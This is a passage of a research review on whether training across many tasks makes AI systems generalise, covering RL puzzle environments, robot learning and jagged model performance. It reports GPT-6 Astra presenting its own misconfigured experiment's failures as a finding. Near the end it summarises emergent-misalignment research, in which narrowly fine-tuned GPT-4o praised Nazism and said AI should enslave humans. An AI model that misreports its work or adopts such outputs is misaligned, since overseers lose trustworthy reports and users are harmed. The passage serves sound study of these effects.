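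In some later results, performance flattened less as tasks were added. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which performance again rose by a similar amount with each doubling of tasks. The point where performance flattens probably depends on which tasks are added.

### Reinforcement learning on 256 kinds of puzzle

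Instruction tuning shows a model the right answers, but in reinforcement learning the model has to find them itself by writing several answers to each problem, which a program scores.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of breadth in this setting. It introduces 400 "environments", each a program that generates unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or integrating a function, and checks the answers. The model must solve each problem without running any code. Once it correctly answers at least 90% of the hardest current problems, the program adds a more difficult level.

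Zeng and colleagues trained four language models, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, on each of four collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, and set aside 50 other environments for testing. Each collection contained all the smaller ones. The smallest had only multiplication, the next added division, sorting and a number game, and the third added problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. Every model did better on the test environments as the collection grew.

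The design rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that more environments meant more data. Every run used the same training setup, with 128 problems per update and 16 answers to each, so models with more environments had less practice at each one. The multiplication model couldn't run out of new problems either, because its program could always generate longer numbers. Computing time wasn't exactly equal, since it depended on answer length and on how many uninformative problems the training method discarded, but this difference seems unlikely to explain a consistent pattern across four models.

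A more serious concern is how closely the test resembles the training. Zeng and colleagues chose the 50 held-out environments at random, and some have near relatives among the 256:

| Held-out environment | Relative in the 256-environment collection |
|---|---|
| Skyscraper puzzle | Skyscraper sum puzzle |
| Sorting with two stacks | Sorting with one stack |
| Finding a minimum spanning tree | Counting minimum spanning trees |
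| Countdown, closest result | Countdown, exact result |

None of these relatives is in the 16-environment collection. Some of the gain from 16 to 256 environments could therefore come from practising similar puzzles, just as learning to add 1 helped small transformers learn to subtract 1. The gains from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 16 are harder to explain this way, because the smaller collections contain few close relatives of the test puzzles. There was only one collection of each size, so the results also depend on which environments happened to be in it.

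Training on puzzles also helped with less similar problems. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-weight model that had stopped improving on its original training data and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points, with more than three times the computation. The comparison isn't a test of breadth, however, because the original data was also varied, with about 136,000 problems from five domains. The model had already practised a great deal on that data, while the environments were new to it and adjusted their difficulty. Either of these advantages could have produced the larger gain.

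### InternBootcamp and the tasks learned only in a mixture

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with more tasks in *InternBootcamp*. A language model wrote most of the task programs, and the researchers filtered out faulty ones, leaving 704. They then trained a 7-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning on random selections of 8, 32, 128 or 512 tasks. On a test with 118 kinds of task, the score rose steadily with the number of training tasks, even though the model practised each task less.

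This result is weaker than the one from RLVE, partly because the runs with 8 tasks ended after 300 steps, while the others could continue to 500. The 8-task models' answers to a problem had become usually all right or all wrong, which leaves reinforcement learning with no better and worse answers to compare. Part of the benefit of having more tasks may have been that the models could keep learning for longer. RLVE's adjustable difficulty largely avoids this problem.

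The test also included kinds of task that could appear in training. Li and colleagues removed identical problems but acknowledge that the categories may overlap. Suppose all 118 test tasks were among the 704. A random selection of 8 would then contain about one of them on average, and a selection of 512 about 86. The larger selection would do better on the test even if training on one task never helped with another. The real overlap could be smaller, but Li and colleagues' scores don't distinguish learning more of the test's tasks from generalising to new ones.

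Li and colleagues found three training tasks that the model couldn't learn when trained on each one alone: Hyperbaton (which concerns word order), translating statements into formal logic, and a word puzzle called Wordscapes. When they trained it on the mixture of 512 tasks, its performance on all three improved markedly after about 300 steps. They call this an "emergent moment".

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. If each answer has a probability *p* of being right, the chance of at least one success is

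$$1-(1-p)^8$$

When *p* is 0.1%, the model gets a correct answer to learn from on fewer than one problem in a hundred. If practice on other tasks raises *p* to 2%, it gets one on about 15 in a hundred. The other tasks might teach something simple, such as checking each step, or something more specific to logic or words. This resembles the city-map experiment, in which models learned to tell whether two lines cross only when they also trained on another task.

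These three tasks were in the training mixture, so learning them was transfer rather than untrained behaviour. Li and colleagues compared the 512-task mixture only with training on each task alone, so the result doesn't show that the model needed hundreds of tasks. Adding one well-chosen task might have been enough, as it was for the line-crossing task.

They also trained a 32-billion-weight model on the full set of more than 1,000 tasks, in several ways:

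| Training | InternBootcamp's own test | Average of nine outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.9 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 61.1 | 53.2 |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 59.5 | 61.8 |

Reinforcement learning alone nearly doubled the score on the project's own test but hardly changed scores on outside benchmarks. It raised those scores much more after the model had studied worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Nearly half of that gain came from one science test, on which the worked solutions had lowered the score from 44.7% to 26.2% before reinforcement learning raised it to 60.7%. The worked solutions also included extra mathematics problems from other sources. How practice on a thousand tasks affected other work therefore depended on what the model could already do.

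### New skills or existing ones

Li and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can't add knowledge and suggest that more tasks help a model apply the knowledge it already has. Yue and colleagues (2025) had made a stronger version of this argument in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. This measure is called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If a model gets a problem right with probability *p* each time, then

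$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

averaged over the problems. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time on every problem. After reinforcement learning, it is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the problems and never right on the rest:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve fewer problems than the original. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, mostly made models more likely to use solutions they could already find.

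There have been two main replies. Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that a base model often reaches the right final answer through faulty reasoning, especially in mathematics, where it has hundreds of chances to guess a number. When they counted only attempts with correct reasoning, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept its advantage at high values of *k*. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on a wider range of problems, and it solved some that the original model failed no matter how many attempts the original was given. Zeng and colleagues later improved the *ProRL* model with 400 puzzles.

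ProRL is reasonable evidence that long and varied reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. But no number of failures proves that the model lacked an ability before training. A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of solving a problem would fail 256 times in a row about 97% of the time. If training raised that chance to one in two, the model would look as if it had gained a new skill, and the practical effect for users would be much the same.

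Whether training creates a behaviour or brings it out matters more for INSYTE's explanation than for its practical conclusion. A safety engineer needs to know what a system is likely to do in either case. But if reinforcement learning on many tasks mainly brings out existing skills, the model learned its general principles in pretraining, and the later tasks only made them easier to use. RLVE can't show which happened in its models, because Zeng and colleagues scored only one answer to each held-out problem. To find out, they would need to compare many attempts at the same problems before and after training, for each of the four collections.

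### More tasks or more environments

Researchers in this area use the word "environment" in different ways. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes separating three ways of expanding an agent's training. A developer can collect more attempts at the same tasks, add tasks under the same rules, or add environments with different rules. The rules include which actions the agent can take, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task is a goal within those rules, with its own constraints, starting conditions and check for success.

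For instance, an assistant that books flights through a company's travel system gets a new task when someone asks it to book a train in the same system. It gets a new environment when the company switches to a system with different commands, error messages and delays. Zhang and colleagues count two environments as different only if the agent could discover a difference by acting in them, so rewriting the travel system's internal code without changing its behaviour would not create a new environment.

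They measure an agent's dependence on familiar rules by the average gap between its performance in its training environment, *E*₀, and in others:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_E\big[\,|V(E)-V(E_0)|\,\big]$$

*V* is the agent's average score across the tasks in an environment after a fixed number of adaptation steps. An agent that scores 0.9 in its training environment and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three others has a gap of 0.3. Training the agent on more tasks in the original environment could raise its score there without reducing the gap.

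By this definition, most of RLVE's environments look more like tasks. The model always reads a problem and writes an answer, and only the puzzle and the checking program change. RLVE therefore supports a claim about task types, which is what INSYTE counts as breadth. Adding environments in Zhang and colleagues' sense is closer to increasing environmental diversity, which INSYTE scores separately. Breadth and environmental diversity can vary independently, since a system can do the same job under many sets of rules.

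Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent must train in many environments to adapt to new rules. Their position paper has no experiments, so this remains a proposal. They accept that adding tasks may be enough for an agent whose environment is stable, and that a few well-designed environments may be more useful than many poor ones.

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have limited success on new tasks even when it acts in the same way, in this case by typing commands into a computer terminal. The researchers automatically generated 3,255 terminal tasks, such as organising files and analysing logs. After reinforcement learning on these tasks, a 7-billion-weight model's success rate rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out tasks from the same generator, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of harder tasks that people wrote.

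The agents used a terminal in both tests, so the interface can't explain the difference. Gandhi and colleagues found that 39% of their best model's failures on TerminalBench involved repeating the same commands in a loop and 26% involved running out of turns, with some overlap. Many of the remaining failures were in specialised areas, such as code-breaking and bioinformatics, where the model lacked the knowledge it needed. The generator had also kept only tasks that an existing model, o3, could solve, and o3 solved about half of those every time it tried. Thousands of tasks from one source can therefore leave large gaps. Gandhi and colleagues didn't vary the number of tasks, so we can't tell whether a wider selection would have narrowed these gaps.

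### Robots that learn from human video

Robotics has also moved from training on single tasks to training on many. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used one set of weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato showed that one network could do very different tasks, but most of its scores were for tasks it had been trained on. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project combined data from 22 kinds of robot. A model trained on the combined data was tested on skills that were missing from its own robot's data but present in another robot's. It succeeded about three times as often as its predecessor, and its performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the other robot's data. This was transfer between robots, since the skills were already in the training set.

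Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, extended the idea to humans. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, one such model from the company Physical Intelligence, on a mixture of robot data and a few hours of video from people wearing head and wrist cameras. For each of four tests, the human video contained something that the robot data lacked.

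| Test | Shown only in the human video | Robot data only | Robot data and human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, and the last two are scores for placing items correctly. Without the human video, the robot could pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it placed them more or less at random instead of sorting them.

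To study breadth, Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models that had different amounts of robot pretraining. One had none, others had 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, and the last also had data from other kinds of robot. They fine-tuned each model with and without the human video. With no pretraining or 25%, the video didn't help. On the dresser test, it still didn't help at 50% and may have made performance worse. At 75% and above, the video clearly helped, and it helped the model that had also learned from other robots most.

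In the egg test, models without the human video didn't learn to sort, however diverse their pretraining. With the video, sorting improved sharply as pretraining became more diverse. Breadth therefore let the robot learn the behaviour from a source that a narrower robot couldn't use, but didn't produce the behaviour directly. This differs from INSYTE's idea that a broad system will do things nobody trained it to do, because Kareer and colleagues deliberately showed the robot how people sort eggs.

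Their explanation is that diverse pretraining leads the model to represent human and robot actions in the same way. When they plotted the model's representations of both kinds of data, the two formed separate groups without pretraining and overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse. This fits the idea of shared structure well, but it is a correlation, because nobody tested whether the robot would stop learning from the video if the groups were forced apart.

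The effects of the amount of data and its diversity are also hard to separate, because a model pretrained on 25% of the scenes and tasks had both less data and less diverse data.

In a complementary experiment in November 2026, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (*EgoStudy*) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. They tested both a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which predicts future video as well as movements. After further training in a simulated kitchen, the first model's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and the second's from 39.6% to 45.4%.

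Each gain amounts to 13 or 14 extra successes in 240 trials, so much of it could be due to chance. The models' predictions of robot movements are firmer evidence. For both models, errors in predicting how far the wrist would move fell by almost a fifth on data from a real two-handed robot. Predictions of wrist rotation and finger position didn't improve consistently, so a robot may learn from human video where to put its hand but not how to grip. Yuan and colleagues suggest that video gives poor measurements of small movements and that human and robot hands need different adjustments when they touch an object.

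The study also found that as the amount of human video grew, the representations of human and robot data became more alike in the vision-language-action model, but not in the world-action model. Both models still improved, so overlapping representations may help some robots learn from people but don't seem necessary for every design.

Yuan and colleagues also compared models trained on human video from a single source with models trained on a similar number of hours from several sources. The single-source models' errors in predicting wrist movement were 2.8 to 5.7 times as large. Yuan and colleagues say that a difference in robot training also contributed to the gap, so the result is weaker evidence for diversity over quantity than the size of the gap suggests.

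### Two hundred control tasks

The study with the widest range of control tasks is *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026). Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues trained agents on 200 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects, navigation and arcade games, and tested them on 28 others. One agent, MR.Q, learned to predict what would happen after each action and how much reward to expect. The agent it was compared with, Newt, also used its predictions to plan.

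Before any practice on the new tasks, MR.Q had an average normalised score of 0.13 and Newt had 0.09, so training on two hundred tasks gave neither agent much immediate ability on unfamiliar ones. After 200,000 steps of practice on each new task, they reached 0.62 and 0.55. MR.Q's higher scores might mean that it had learned more reusable structure. Because both agents trained on the same tasks, the comparison shows that the learning method matters but can't show how much the number of tasks does.

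Obando-Ceron and colleagues also compared MR.Q with a version that had no learned representation and worked directly from the raw inputs. On one group of tasks, describing 95% of the variation in the agents' internal features took 89 dimensions for MR.Q and 21 for the simpler version. On another group, it took 66 for MR.Q and 15 for the simpler version. Agents trained on exactly the same tasks can therefore differ greatly in how much structure they represent, and counting task types would not reveal this difference.

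### When practice on many objects helps with new ones

In a November 2026 study, Korniak and colleagues did vary the number of tasks. They started from π0.5, the model in the human-video experiment, and improved it by reinforcement learning in simulated homes. Every task was to pick up a certain object in a certain scene. They used between 1 and 144 tasks, with equal numbers of objects and scenes, so 16 tasks meant picking up each of four objects in each of four scenes.

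They compared three ways of learning from practice. The simplest trained the robot to copy its own successful attempts. The other two also trained a critic, a network that estimates how well an action will turn out. In one of these, the robot's own weights stayed fixed and the critic chose among 32 possible actions. In the other, training changed the robot's weights so that it produced actions the critic rated highly.

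Practice on a single task made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. With more tasks, both methods that used a critic began to generalise. Success rates rose from around 30% by up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and by up to 39 points for new objects. Copying successful attempts generalised much less. The choice of method therefore affected both how fast the robot learned its tasks and whether training on a variety of tasks helped it with new ones.

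In this comparison, the robot also got more practice when it had more tasks. It made 20 attempts at each task in each of ten rounds, so one task gave it 200 attempts and 144 tasks gave it 28,800. Some of the gain could come from the extra practice. A smaller experiment kept the amount of practice equal by comparing two sets of eight tasks. One robot practised with a single object in eight scenes, and the other with eight objects in one scene each. With the method in which the critic chose the actions, the robot that practised in varied scenes had a success rate 6.6 points higher in new scenes, and the robot that practised with varied objects had a success rate 9.4 points higher with new objects.

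Results for individual objects also suggest that practice helps more when the training objects resemble the new one. With a critic, practising with a spatula helped the robot pick up a knife more than practising with a box did. Success with forks and knives stopped improving after 64 tasks, and Korniak and colleagues suspect that the objects they added later were too different to help. On wine bottles, the method that changed the robot's weights fell well below the original robot's success rate even with 144 tasks, while the method that left them fixed reached 44%. Average performance across new objects can therefore rise even when performance on one of them falls sharply.

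These results all come from one task type, picking things up. Korniak and colleagues also trained on up to 64 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that often involve quite different movements and goals. They used two of the methods, copying successes and choosing actions with a critic. Neither improved performance on held-out tasks. The critic-based method caused little forgetting, while copying successes made the robot substantially worse at tasks it hadn't practised.

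## Broad competence without general principles

The robots that practised LIBERO tasks got no better at new ones, as one would expect if a network learns a separate local solution for each task. That possibility is the main rival to INSYTE's explanation, and it is hard to rule out because a system with many abilities behaves much the same whether or not anything connects them. The difference appears when the system has to apply something it seems to know to a new purpose.

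### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with laws that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. On solar systems absent from its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

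They then used a test they call an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the examples allow several. To measure it, the researchers fine-tune the network on a small set of made-up data, check its answers on inputs outside that set, and repeat this with many datasets. In each dataset, the right answer depends only on the state of the world, so a network that has learned how that world works should give the same answer for any two inputs that lead to the same state.

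The simplest example is a piece that moves along a line of five positions, starting at the first. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both take it to position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a few labelled sequences, and recorded how it labelled others. They calculated two quantities:

$$R = P(\text{same label} \mid \text{same state}), \qquad D = P(\text{different labels} \mid \text{different states})$$

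Both scores are needed because a network that labels everything 0 gets a perfect *R* and a *D* of zero. In the results below, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. "Untrained" networks were trained only on the made-up data, while "trained" ones had first learned to predict legal moves. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

| Network and world | *R*, untrained | *R*, trained | *D*, untrained | *D*, trained |
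|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, line | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, line | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

All the trained networks were good at choosing legal moves, but in Othello this training made the transformer worse at telling boards apart, probably because different boards can allow exactly the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the legal moves right, having learned as much about the board as its training required.

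The orbit network also did badly on the probe. It often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. After fine-tuning on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best summarised its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the five left out distance altogether. The same search found Newton's law in the predictions of a comparison model that had received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

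That comparison is somewhat unfair because the network could hardly have worked out the masses, which the comparison model received as inputs. A planet's mass affects the force on it but cancels out of its acceleration, so heavy and light planets follow almost the same orbits. The mass shows up mainly as a slight wobble in the sun's position. Jupiter moves the sun by about 0.005 astronomical units, and the network's grid of positions had steps of about 0.014 astronomical units. But this doesn't explain why distance was missing from the formulas, or why the network failed in our own solar system, where the sample forces should have revealed the masses.

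A more important limitation is that the network was trained only to predict the next position. The experiment is strong evidence that a network can perform excellently without learning a general principle, but it leaves open whether wider training would have produced one. The result even fits the breadth claim, since predicting positions alone didn't require learning forces. A more direct test would train the same network on positions, orbital periods and energies together, then measure whether it learned forces more easily.

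The probe also measures what a network readily uses rather than everything it contains. The agents that controlled a simulated arm contained accurate models of the arm but couldn't apply them to new goals, so they would probably have failed a probe like this one. What a network uses matters more for INSYTE's claim than what it contains. Networks with better probe scores were also better at learning to answer new questions about the Othello board, such as which player had more pieces.

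### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network could be competent at many tasks without having learned general principles. In a fractured representation, a model might have one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, so learning a better method in calculus wouldn't help it with physics. In an entangled representation, things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background. Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training tends to produce both, and compare the result to a program full of copied and pasted code.

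Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. Breeding alters the network's connections as well as its weights. They took bred networks, including one that draws a skull, and trained other networks by the standard method to draw the same pictures. Each neuron's activity can be displayed as a picture, so they could see how every network built up its image. The trained networks were fractured and entangled, while the bred ones mostly were not. Adjusting the weights was also much more likely to vary the picture in a meaningful way in a bred network than in a trained one.

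Ordinary tests can miss this difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary data and still give different results when someone intervenes to change part of the system. A system could therefore score well on a benchmark with either representation.

Kumar and colleagues extend the idea to large models only by a loose analogy. A network that draws one skull gains little from reusing its parts, whereas a language model has to do thousands of tasks with the same weights. Unlike the trained networks, the bred ones also started small, grew new connections and were selected by human taste. Their ancestors drew a series of other pictures before any drew a skull. If that varied history kept the bred networks orderly, the experiment would support the breadth claim, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of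 the other differences. Kumar and colleagues say that other ways of using the standard method might avoid fracture.

Two results provide some more direct evidence of local solutions. Vafa and colleagues cite a study in which a language model did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules. Similarly, the city-map model that learned about Atlantis from distances could then use that knowledge only for distances. Neither result shows how common local solutions are in the largest current models. Kumar and colleagues predict that fracture in those models should do the most harm where training data is scarce, at the edges of human knowledge.

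### When tasks interfere with each other

Negative transfer can happen because training adjusts the same weights for every task. For each task, the gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. With two tasks, the usual method adds the gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂ and takes a small step of size η against the total. The error on the first task then changes by about

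$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\,(g_1 \cdot g_1 + g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

The first term always reduces the error. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the second term increases it, and the second task can win if its gradient is larger. For example, suppose a network has only two weights, with *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−3, 1). In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), Yu and colleagues proposed removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other before adding them:

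| Method | Change in error on task 1 | Change in error on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | +2η | −7η |
| Remove the conflict, then add | −0.1η | −η |

With the conflict removed, performance on both tasks improves, but much more slowly. A single harmful step doesn't always matter, because later steps may make up for it. Lasting harm is more likely when the network is too small to do both tasks well.

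Languages provide the best-studied case. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang et al., 2023) trained more than 10,000 small language models covering over 250 languages. Adding moderate amounts of text in other languages improved performance on languages that had little text of their own, especially if the added languages had similar grammar. It consistently worsened performance on languages with plenty of text. Shaham and colleagues (2023) found that severe interference between languages in translation models occurred mainly when the model was very small for the amount of data. Adjusting how often each language pair appeared in training also helped balance the gains and losses.

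Larger models reduce the problem, and the increase in size needed is modest. *ATLAS* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights. It estimates that doubling the number of languages without losing performance requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then needs only 83% as much text as before, so training on more languages together is beneficial on balance, provided that the model grows.

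The robot got worse at picking up wine bottles after practising with other objects, which suggests that size doesn't remove every conflict between tasks. Small transformers also did worse at subtracting 1 when trained on 16 tasks than on eight, but that can happen without any conflict between gradients, because each task gets a smaller share of the training.

Negative transfer doesn't fit the rival explanation well, because tasks with completely separate solutions couldn't interfere with each other. It suggests that the tasks share weights without sharing a principle, which is closer to entanglement. The improvement in larger models is also ambiguous, because a larger model may have found what the tasks have in common or may just have enough room to keep them apart. Only positive transfer distinguishes these possibilities, as when training on related languages improves a model's performance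 in a language with little text.

### Uneven performance at real work

The strongest current models can do a very wide range of tasks, but not equally well. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "jagged", meaning that a model can match experts on hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set an employee, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports that six models, including newer versions of both, still failed to meet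 the full standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index, so a common factor in benchmark scores did not capture a large difference in how well they did this work.

OpenAI found a similar spread among its own researchers' assignments, which it describes in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between August and mid-October, its agents completed an estimated 79% of assignments to monitor training runs without human help, but only 25% of those to write code for running and serving models. Success has also risen quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures by how long the work would take a person:

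| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so not all of the rise necessarily reflects better models.

Uneven scores are weak evidence against general principles. People's abilities are uneven too, and a physicist who spells poorly may still understand physics. Some tasks are harder than others, some depend on context the model doesn't have, and developers train more on work that a program can check. Training choices probably explain why different models have different weak points. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa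 and colleagues (2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on 206 tasks from 11 specialised fields, but also judged it bad at software engineering.

Failure to apply one principle consistently is more telling. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A system that can plan an experiment can presumably distinguish an equipment fault from a result, but GPT-6 Astra didn't do so here. Nobody checked whether it would have recognised the same mistake in someone else's work. If it would have, this is an example of a fractured principle.

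Many of these gaps close within months. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an Epoch researcher's attempt to automate his own job in February 2026. One agent built a working web page for a complex economic model, but its numbers were wrong. Another copied the main text of an article from one website to another but made up the footnotes. By October, Fable 5.1 was good enough at basic charts for Epoch to drop that task from its test and partly automate it. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

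How a model improves could help distinguish the two explanations. If each weakness disappears only after developers train on that kind of task, the model is probably learning a separate solution for each kind. If training on some tasks also fixes weaknesses in others, it is learning something more general. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, because they rarely know what a company has added to its training data.

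### Recombination and the mathematics of 2026

*AGI as Second Being* (Wang and Ji, 2025) argues on philosophical grounds against treating breadth as intelligence. Wang and Ji argue that a system can answer questions in medicine, law and physics by recombining earlier data, without understanding any of these fields. In their view, intelligence requires three kinds of depth: generating new concepts and showing why they explain things better than the old ones, reconciling conflicting ideas by giving reasons, and keeping a consistent position over time or explaining why it has changed. They consider breadth valuable only if it grows out of these kinds of depth.

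In one thought experiment, Wang and Ji imagine an infinite library that contains every possible book, and a machine that instantly fetches whichever book has the right answer to a question. The machine never makes a mistake, yet they say it isn't intelligent because it generates nothing. The example is persuasive only if we ignore how the machine chooses. The library also contains every wrong answer, so the machine needs some way to recognise the right one, and for an unsolved problem that may be as hard as solving it.

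AI systems have since solved problems whose answers were not in any existing book. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* credits Fable with resolving the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about which polynomial formulas have an inverse that is also polynomial. It also credits OpenAI's Astra with resolving ten other major open problems. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that in November 2026 a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports solutions to two open problems in theoretical physics.

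Most of these results came from general-purpose models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model that helped solve the mathematical problems as a leader in computer use, software and professional work, and OpenAI advertises it for filling in forms and organising calendars. Mowshowitz discusses Fable 5.2 as an option for everyday use, though best suited to hard problems. The quantum proof is a less clear case, since it came from a research system built around a model that the public can't use. Even a general-purpose model can owe its mathematical ability mainly to intensive training in mathematics. To find out what its other training contributed, researchers would have to compare it with a model of the same size trained on mathematics alone.

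The proofs rule out the crudest form of the recombination argument, in which a model only repeats or rearranges answers it has seen. They also count against Wang and Ji's claim that language models imitate the form of reasoning without connecting its content, at least in mathematics, where a long proof fails if its steps don't fit together. Since unsolved problems are at the edge of human knowledge, the proofs also count against a strong version of Kumar and colleagues' prediction. The same models can still be unreliable on simple questions. According to AGI Friday, Fable got one wrong that Google's Gemini got right, weeks after Fable had resolved the Jacobian conjecture.

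Wang and Ji can reply that a proof may combine known techniques in a new order. One test they suggest is inventing and justifying a mathematical conjecture, which is different from proving one that a person has already stated. Hong's November results give this reply some support, because the models tended to reuse existing ideas in research tasks. But if any new arrangement of known steps counts as recombination, most human proofs do too, and the term no longer distinguishes people from machines. Wang and Ji also say that a system with genuine understanding but without their three kinds of depth would refute their theory. No such system could exist, because they define understanding by those kinds of depth.

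INSYTE's claim doesn't depend on who is right about this. A general principle only has to give correct behaviour outside the training tasks, and recombining familiar methods can do that. A system that combines what it knows about chemistry and software could surprise a safety engineer without inventing a new concept. The proofs are less useful as examples of such surprises because developers train these models to solve mathematical problems. A proof of an open conjecture is therefore a new and very difficult case of a familiar task type, and it would add nothing to the model's task coverage or breadth score.

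## Unplanned conduct and the safety testing of broad systems

Most behaviour that worries safety engineers requires no exceptional ability, so they need evidence about what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour on unrelated ones.

### Insecure code and bad advice

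In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer in the data was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests. But it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give dangerous advice to people with everyday problems, and claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had first reported this effect a year earlier in *Emergent Misalignment*, which gave it its name. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want.

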